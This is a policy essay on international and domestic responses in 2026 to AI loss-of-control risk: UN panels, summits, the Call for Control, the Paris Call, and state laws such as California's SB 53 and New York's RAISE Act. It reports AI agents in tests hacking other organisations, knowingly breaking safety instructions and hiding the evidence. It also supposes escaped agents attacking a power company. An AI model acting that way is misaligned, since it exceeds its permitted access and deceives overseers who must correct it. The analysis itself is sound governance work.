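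Bengio said three conditions for loss of control had come together: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), draws two lessons. The first is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which companies know how to improve. The second, more serious lesson is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. If so, a future agent might understand its safeguards and plan around them.

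The incident supports the first lesson more strongly than the second. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so their hacking is less surprising than it would be from an agent that books flights. But hiding the evidence was not part of the test, and the Panel notes that researchers have observed misaligned goals elsewhere.

The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as a sign that systems will remain controllable. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any of them.

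News coverage dropped this careful wording. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggested only that countries might now have a shared security interest in AI safety, in addition to the responsibility that companies have for it. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety "must no longer" be treated as merely a corporate matter, and reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology. The Panel had made no such call, and it doesn't speak for the UN. Its mandate is to inform without prescribing, but busy ministers may still get a prescriptive version of its findings from the news.

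### Talks in Geneva, a proposal in Bridgetown

Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Ressa had told reporters that prescriptions would come from this meeting, but few did. The written result was a summary by the co-chairs, which commits no government to anything.

*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) was more positive. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote it with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. The two led the Dialogue's work on safe and trustworthy AI. They report that 170 countries took part and found some common ground. They want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds.

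Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also describe a serious flaw. Scientists who study the risks and diplomats who negotiate about them work on separate tracks, "with no structured way to talk to one another". Bengio wanted to keep politics out of the science, but this separation can also prevent scientific findings from influencing negotiations. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a formal channel between the two groups before the next Dialogue in May 2027. The channel could work without letting governments edit the findings, for example by requiring the Panel's members to present them and governments to reply.

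They also propose a common safety baseline, built from existing standards, and a trust fund to pay for poorer countries and civil society groups to attend the Dialogue. Without the fund, a country with a seat could be unable to afford to send anyone who understands the subject.

#### A framework that isn't a treaty

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. Global Issues reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome and expected a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and ministers from Norway and Finland to attend.

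Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at the summit. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that can't do these things alone. Gill presented it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. Guterres told the summit that he wanted comparable assessments and common terminology, not one model for every country, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). For example, if Kenya and Singapore tested AI models the same way, Kenya could use Singapore's results and still decide for itself which AI models to allow.

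Reports differ on how much Guterres asked governments to do. According to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight. But the UN News Service, in a report carried by allAfrica, quotes him asking them to "begin discussions" on one. A first meeting in October 2027 would satisfy only the second version. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to decide which version to pursue.

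Oversight is the hardest part, because a framework that is neither a treaty nor a regulation gives inspectors no right to enter a laboratory. Developers could let inspectors in voluntarily, or national governments could require them to by law. The framework could make national inspections easier to compare but couldn't replace them.

The summit also produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which mainly urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that countries could share computing power.

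Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the hosts without firm promises of money. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors. The sum is less than half a percent of what the four largest American AI companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2026. The fund was probably at least as important as the framework to many governments at the summit. If the money doesn't come, they may be less willing to discuss frontier risks.

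### The Call for Control

The Norwegian prime minister and the Finnish president needed nobody's permission to launch the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
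2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

It is odd to ask companies for "mandatory" testing, because only a government can make testing mandatory in any useful sense. The signatories lead governments and could have promised to pass a law requiring it at home, but they didn't.

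The third request is the most ambitious, but the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" an institution, which requires little of them. The signatories also didn't say which capabilities should trigger a meeting of states. As Hindustan Times points out, governments would still have to negotiate those details.

By 20 November, Gill counted 32 states and the Commission, up from 20 states at launch two months earlier. This is a respectable increase, though joining requires almost nothing of a government.

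The leaders' Call for Control doesn't explicitly ask for a slowdown in AI development. Amodei, Altman and Musk, whose companies build the technology, had called for one earlier that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The signatories want to reduce the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and some may have feared that a slowdown would leave their countries permanently behind.

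Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute thought that week's UN speeches and initiatives fell short. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for pacing, coordination and capacity-building but wanted practical solutions. The Call for Control deserves this criticism because it assigns nobody a task with a deadline.

### The Paris Call

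The Paris Call of 9 November brought in companies as well as states. Its signatories promised to have outsiders test powerful models and to alert one another to serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, according to The Next Web, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

Some companies therefore made promises about their own conduct, which no company did in the Call for Control. They also kept a good deal of freedom, because the promise of outside testing applies "where appropriate" and the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. If a company tested a model internally, decided that an outside test wasn't appropriate and released the model, it would be hard to show that the company had broken its promise. The promise to share alerts is easier to check afterwards, because journalists or investigators may discover an incident that a signatory kept quiet.

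The counts of signatories differ. The Next Web reported six countries and ten companies at the launch. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Either the number of states almost tripled in the 11 days before Gill's count or the first count was incomplete.

Macron's proposal to make the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access would make a voluntary text nearly binding. But France couldn't impose this condition alone, because EU law governs the sale of AI models across the single market. The condition would also be hard to apply while the principles contain phrases like "where appropriate", since nearly any company could claim to comply.

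### The G7, Washington and Beijing

The G7 has a fixed membership, so it can't limit itself to states that are willing to act. In 2023 its governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, known as the Hiroshima code. They asked companies to look for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Ministers meeting in Seoul a year later were roughly as specific.

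At the G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the leaders issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity*. It was mostly about helping small firms and public services adopt AI and about the electricity AI would need. The G7 still had the same seven members, so a growing membership can't explain the change. The Paris summit had dropped severe risks four months earlier, and a new American government and the wish for investment are plausible reasons for both changes.

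France hosted the next G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, before the public learned about OpenAI's agents. In September, Støre wanted the G7 and G20 to address the control of frontier models, which suggests that he didn't think the Évian summit had dealt with it.

The smallest useful coalition would be the United States and China. The Straits Times reports that senior officials from the two governments met on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and promised further talks on AI safety. The governments are also setting up a hotline. This contact went ahead in the same week that Trump mocked warnings about AI at the General Assembly, so his speech was a poor guide to what his officials would discuss.

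A hotline could keep one country from retaliating for an AI accident that it mistook for an attack. Suppose an American company's agents escape and break into the computers of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. A quick call explaining what had happened, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might stop them. But the hotline would not keep the agents from escaping, and it would help only if the American government knew about the escape in time.

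### How far each initiative has got

None of these initiatives has reached the binding-rule stage of the six steps from speech to conduct, and there is little sign yet that any has changed what developers do.

| Initiative | Furthest step | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Institution with staff | It can't recommend measures, and it covers far more than catastrophe |
| Global Dialogue | Mention | Governments agreed no text on the risk |
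| Bridgetown summit | Mention | The hosts issued an appeal, and governments negotiated nothing |
| Call for Control | Wording in an agreed text | The signatories mostly ask others to act |
| Paris Call | Specific commitment, though a weak one | No deadlines or common limits |
| G7 | Wording in an agreed text in 2023 | The leaders turned to adoption in 2025 |
| US–China talks | Specific commitment to talk | The hotline deals with incidents after they begin |

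The UN has produced the most durable institution, while the smaller coalitions have made the clearest requests. This is roughly what their memberships would suggest. Nearly every government can support a panel that does not prescribe policy, but fewer will sign a text calling for verification.

### Did the forums revive the concern?

The autumn of 2026 offers some support for the view that international forums are especially receptive to warnings of catastrophe. The UN already had a scientific panel, which warned of catastrophic outcomes on 1 July, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack. The panel was then able to produce a brief on the attack within about two months. High-level week brought leaders to one city, and the Security Council heard from scientists and company heads.

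The order of events fits another explanation better. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in July that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%. Days later, the heads of three leading companies called for a slowdown. The Call for Control and the Security Council meeting came after these events.

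The signatories of the Call for Control give the same explanation. They cite warnings from leading scientists and executives, as well as AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and gained access to real-world systems. In Bridgetown, Guterres likewise cited recent cyberattacks and outages, along with AI developers' warnings about existential risk.

The New Delhi summit in February is the most useful comparison. It also had a scientific report to draw on and was at least as international as the September meetings, but governments left risk out of its declaration. A forum and a report were therefore not enough to make governments speak about risk. Something else must have changed by September, and the incidents in between are the obvious candidate.

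The comparison isn't perfect. The leaders who signed the Call for Control chose to do so, and some may have been just as worried in February but unwilling to argue with their Indian hosts. In that case, the incidents only made it easier for them to say in public what they already thought. Some of the new concern was also not about extinction. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora recall that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had warned G20 finance officials that so many institutions rely on the same few AI models that one weakness could spread quickly. A finance minister could support the Call for Control for that reason alone.

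The incidents and the companies' warnings therefore probably did most to revive the concern, while the forums influenced how governments responded. Diplomats had been discussing shared standards, independent evaluation and verification for years, so those ideas were available when their leaders wanted to respond within weeks. Without the UN, the same alarm might have led only to a few angry speeches in national parliaments, or to separate laws with nothing in common.

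### Asking others to stop

Most governments that sign these texts don't host a frontier developer. According to the Panel's July report, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Even if the countries behind the Call for Control had produced all 13, they would account for only 12% of the total. They are asking others to accept burdens that they will mostly avoid, and a sceptic may reasonably doubt that Norway would be as keen on verification if inspectors were visiting a Norwegian rival to OpenAI.

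They could still be right about the danger. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders.

The signatories also have some power. The European Commission signed, and it helps enforce the rules for one of the world's largest markets. The Dutch prime minister signed too, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which has more than 80% of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the signatories made outside testing a condition of selling AI models in their countries, or of buying chipmaking machines, they would be doing much more than making a moral appeal.

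So far they have not threatened to use either ASML or market access. Using ASML would hurt a Dutch company and invite retaliation from Washington, so market access is the more realistic threat. But it wouldn't affect models that a developer keeps for its own research.

These countries can also offer legitimacy. Poorer countries may suspect that the United States and China would use a safety agreement to keep the technology for themselves. A rule that Kenya and South Africa had helped write would be harder to dismiss on those grounds, and governments that accept a rule are more likely to report smuggled chips or lend inspectors. Guterres argues that only the UN has the legitimacy to lead, because the whole world is represented there, but he admits that it isn't adequately equipped for the shift of power towards a few companies.

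Legitimacy has had little visible effect on Washington or Beijing so far, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either had committed to anything in Bridgetown. Legitimacy might matter more to a later American government, or after a disaster. In the meantime, the signatories could make their request more credible by requiring, in their own countries, the tests they ask companies to run.

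## The startup argument in domestic lawmaking

If one of the leaders who signed the Call for Control proposed a testing law at home, opponents would soon say that it would hurt startups. They would argue that safety rules for AI burden young companies and so cost the country growth and competitiveness. This startup argument has four premises:

1. Complying with a rule has fixed costs, which weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
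2. Rules meant for frontier models reach those small firms.
3. A country that loses its startups loses growth and comes to depend on foreign suppliers.
4. The catastrophic risk is too speculative to justify these losses.

The first premise is plainly true, which makes the argument sound stronger than it is. The second premise matters just as much, and anyone can check it by reading a law's thresholds.

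### Who holds which premise

Suppose a law requires a company to employ a few people to write safety plans and reports, at a cost of $1 million a year. Compliance would take 0.2% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $500 million and half at one that brings in $2 million.

Venture investors have a financial reason to make this argument. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, has invested billions of dollars in young AI companies such as the coding startup Cursor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Both men fund Leading the Future, a campaign network that supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. They speak partly for startups, but their firm also has a large stake in OpenAI.

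The third premise has a European version, about depending on American models, and an American one, about losing to China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that differing state rules "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a frontier-safety rule.

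People who agree that catastrophe is speculative can reach opposite conclusions about regulation. Investors and officials such as Kratsios want fewer rules. Critics who put present harms first want more rules, aimed at what companies already do to workers, consumers and privacy. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, for example, complains that the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for the industry (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

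A speculative risk can still justify a rule if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people by one in 10,000. On average it would prevent 1,000 deaths at $1 million each, which is cheap by the standards of road safety. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten million, it would prevent an average of one death for the same $1 billion. Nobody can show which figure is closer to the truth, so this premise is harder to settle than the others.

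#### Do large companies spread fear to shut out rivals?

Some investors add that large companies promote fear of AI to protect themselves from competition. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared support for AI regulation to support for Prohibition in the United States, which came from both sincere Baptists and bootleggers who profited from it. He suggested that some AI executives were the bootleggers, because rules could protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

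The California law that Anthropic supported mostly binds companies as large as Anthropic itself, so it would do little to shut out startups. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is still reasonable, since the company both warns of catastrophe and funds campaigns for stricter rules.

Executives also disagree with each other. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts that members of the industry's elite published between 2017 and 2025, and found a broad range of attitudes. A common tactic was to acknowledge a risk and then propose more technology as the remedy. The sample is small, but it suggests that some executives who talk about danger are promoting their products rather than asking for regulation.

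### Why the argument works in a legislature

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Each member of a small group with a lot at stake gains enough from a campaign to help pay for it. In a large group, each member gains little and gets the benefit whether or not they contribute, so most people leave the work to others.

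Suppose a safety rule would cost 20 companies $5 million each and bring 300 million people a benefit worth $1 each. The rule's benefits would total $300 million and its costs $100 million, but each company has a reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator over a dollar. The imbalance is worse for catastrophic risk because many of the people a rule would protect live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote for the legislators who decide.

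NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that opponents can also block or dilute a federal bill in the United States more easily than supporters can pass it, because it must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto.

Governments often make a ministry whose job is to help industry responsible for AI. In Britain that is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in India it is the ministry for electronics and information technology, and in the United States the centre that tests models is part of the Commerce Department. Officials there hear from companies far more often than from people who fear that AI could cause extinction. A legislature can choose a different kind of agency. California sends reports of serious AI incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York has chosen its financial regulator.

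Ministers in countries without a frontier developer can easily see the risk as somebody else's problem. They have a point, because a domestic limit on frontier training would restrain no one in their own country and wouldn't bind a laboratory in California.

Olson's logic can also work against companies. Data centres burden identifiable neighbours, who have good reason to organise. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). People who worry about extinction have no such local grievance to unite them.

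### California's two bills

Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that the bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to have annual independent audits from 2026, and barred them from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm.

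Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but the reason he gave was nearly the opposite of the startup argument. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, his objection supports regulating more small developers.

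Newsom expressed concern about innovation and noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he didn't mention startups, and he rejected the fourth premise outright by writing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The message gives only his public reasons, and his private ones may have been different.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes him as saying the law "strikes that balance" between protecting people and letting the industry grow. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, which rules about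 sales don't cover.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept companies' assessments of internal models out of public view. They also dropped a requirement, described in an earlier Assembly analysis, for outside audits starting in 2030. AI safety groups, unions and Anthropic supported the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

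Newsom signed a law that, unlike the bill it replaced, cannot block the release of an AI model. Neither would have applied to an ordinary startup, so weakening the requirements mainly helped large developers.

SB 53 nevertheless shows that domestic politics can address catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers an incident in which a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. California's legislators passed this binding law seven months after governments at the Paris summit left severe risks out of a non-binding text.

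### New York follows California

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wanted developers to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and wanted to ban the release of high-risk models. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the group's complaint that the bill was part of a patchwork of state laws that would "open the door for China".

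The network's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent $118,350 against Bores in one week. Shortly after the advertisements began, reports appeared that Governor Kathy Hochul might weaken the bill (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*). She signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). The timing fits the idea that money changed the law, but Hochul may instead have wanted companies to face the same rules in both states.

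The legislature's amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York kept its 72-hour deadline for developers to report a critical incident, which is shorter than California's (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

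The change of threshold was a real concession to some young companies. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but doesn't sell anything yet would have counted as a large developer under the first version of the Act. Under the amended version, it would be exempt from the main duties because it has no revenue, even though it might be building the most capable system in the world.

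### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

Mistral, the French startup at the centre of the AI Act negotiations, was building its own large models and raised €105 million in June 2023. Kraus (2025) recounts in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much.

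Late that year, France, Germany and Italy opposed the planned rules for general-purpose models. In a joint paper, they argued for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could compete globally. France had proposed extending the Act to these models 18 months earlier. Kraus thinks Mistral's rise makes this reversal easier to understand, but adds that much wealthier technology companies were probably lobbying too.

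The three governments got part of what they wanted. The Act kept binding rules for general-purpose models but reserved the heaviest duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, for the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of open-source models below that level are also exempt from some of the lighter duties.

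In this case the second premise was true, because the Act could apply to Mistral. But that is hardly an objection to the Act. A rule for frontier models should apply to any company that builds one, because a dangerous model is no safer when it comes from a young company.

Mistral's supporters had a better case on the third premise. If Europe had no developer of its own, it would depend on American companies and have less influence over how anyone builds such models. That is a good reason to help Mistral with the costs of compliance, perhaps by paying for independent tests, but a much weaker reason to do without the tests.

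### Would the rules reach a startup with 30 staff?

Most AI startups adapt a model that somebody else has trained, rather than training a frontier model themselves. They often do this by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on their own data). The table shows how large a developer must be before the main duties apply, and when a company that adapts a model would count as a developer.

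| Law or bill | Threshold for the main duties | Companies that adapt a model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that costs over $100 million | Fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that costs over $10 million |
| SB 53 | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | The company's own computing must pass 10²⁶ FLOP |
| RAISE Act, first version | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Small models that imitate larger ones count from $5 million, but the $100 million minimum still applies |
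| RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Modification that uses over a third of the original model's computing |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed in Congress) | Training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | The company must train such a model itself |

Suppose a startup with 30 staff rents 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days to fine-tune an existing model. If each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, the startup uses about 8 × 10²² FLOP and pays roughly $140,000. It would need to use about 360 times as much computing, and spend about 70 times as much money, to fall under SB 1047.

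SB 53 adds the computing used in a model's original training to that used in any later fine-tuning, so the startup's finished product could count as a frontier model if the original was one. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or plans to use, the amount of computing that defines a frontier model. The natural reading is that the law does not cover the startup. Even if a court disagreed, a company with revenue below $500 million would be exempt from the main duties. It would still have to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical incidents.

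Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. With 8 × 10²² FLOP, the startup would exceed that threshold only if the original took less than about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a small fraction of what frontier models need. It would then have to provide documentation and a copyright policy for its changes, but it would have no duties on systemic risk.

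So the second premise fails for this startup, except perhaps for some paperwork in Europe. It would hold for a laboratory with 30 staff whose backers could pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $170 million at the same prices. None of these laws exempts a developer for having few employees.

### Open models and later amendments

A defender of the startup argument can reply that a law can hurt a startup it doesn't cover. The 30-person company needs a model it can adapt, and may rely on one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. That developer may stop publishing them if the law makes it nervous.

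This was a fair objection to SB 1047. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model, including those modified by others, wouldn't cause critical harm. A company can't supervise thousands of strangers, so its lawyers might well have told it to keep the weights private. A startup would then have had to pay for access, or switch to a foreign model and become dependent in the way described in the third premise. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, under which a developer that publishes weights mostly has to describe how it manages the risks and report what goes wrong.

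There is also a safety argument on the other side, because developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the harm to startups that lose access to it is real but probably small compared with the danger.

The other reply is that thresholds don't last. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* assured small developers that the bill would never apply to them unless the legislature passed another law. That was right about the cost thresholds of $100 million and $10 million, but starting in 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold. According to the LessWrong version of the guide, the economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball answered that regulators, once they exist, look for more things to regulate.

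SB 53 gives this worry some support. The legislature declared that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

A fixed computing threshold can also come to cover smaller companies without any amendment. If the price of computing halved every two years, a 10²⁶ FLOP run that costs $170 million today would cost about $10 million in eight years, which many startups could afford. The revenue test would still exempt them from SB 53's main duties.

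So far, legislators have mostly weakened their AI bills and laws. California replaced a strict bill with a mild one, New York narrowed its law before it took effect, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced its broader AI Act with a version that requires less testing. The incidents of summer 2026 could reverse this trend, but a startup choosing where to locate today has more evidence of laws weakening than spreading.

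### India and Britain

India has no frontier-safety bill, so companies have had no threshold to dispute. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and rely on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. CPPR, a policy research centre in Kochi, says the government treats AI policy as a matter of growth and access because of the country's development gaps and many languages.

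CPPR, however, thinks concentrated market power is more likely than compliance costs to limit AI's benefits. If so, an Indian startup has less to fear from a safety law than from a supplier that raises its prices. A frontier-safety law in India would restrain few Indian developers anyway. It would mainly set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell there, and India gives up that leverage by relying on voluntary promises.

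In Britain, members of parliament have raised the risk of extinction from AI. Iqbal Mohamed secured a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and some speakers described an existential risk from the most powerful models. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber, where debates don't end in a vote on the subject.

In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*, Ben Spencer replied for the Conservative opposition. He called it naive at best to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI, and said Britain must not be left behind. He wanted cheaper energy, more investment and access to data for the British AI industry, and warned against copying the EU.

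But Spencer also used growth as an argument for clearer rules. Labour had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful models, but the minister responsible had since suggested there would be no general AI law in this Parliament. Spencer said this uncertainty discouraged investment. A government that worries about startups could therefore pass a short law with a high threshold, so that small companies would know it didn't apply to them.

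The debate changed no law, but it showed that existential risk was not taboo in a national parliament. The reply relied on arguments about defence and foreign rivals at least as much as on arguments about startups.

### Campaign money and lobbying

Both sides spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. Leading the Future's rival is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards.

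| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with his wife Anna | Anthropic, and donors including Dario Amodei |
| Raised | About $125 million | About $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
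| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest mainly from NDTV Profit. Other counts are lower. Stan cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million in AI money across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference may come from spending on other races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the election for governor of Florida. Not all of Anthropic's donations belong in these totals. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that the group not spend the money on elections.

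Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading, because it mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Its clearest victory was the defeat of Bores in a New York congressional race. But Micah Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, and the contest mobilised the network's opponents. Brockman then withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. In Florida, the network's candidate won and endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed.

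Public First was able to match its rival because Anthropic and a few rich donors were willing to pay a large share themselves. Olson's logic might suggest that the safety side would raise little money, since the people it would protect are so numerous and scattered. This funding makes it harder to claim that domestic politics is closed to safety advocates, but it leaves them dependent on a company they want governments to regulate.

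Campaigns for Congress are only part of the spending. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. State legislators have written most of the frontier-safety laws so far. Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline is a watchdog group's total, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. Anthropic also outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year, by $3.53 million to $2.22 million. Since Anthropic supports stricter rules, a rise in lobbying doesn't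 by itself show that companies are pushing harder against regulation.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Companies that lose in state legislatures can ask the federal government to override the state laws. Their main argument is that 50 different sets of rules would cost small companies the most. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, made this argument at a panel in December 2026 and warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

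By early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while leaving them free to protect children and prosecute fraud.

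In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the Commission has no such power. Colorado rewrote its law while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The lawsuits may therefore have influenced the rewrite without settling whether the federal government was right.

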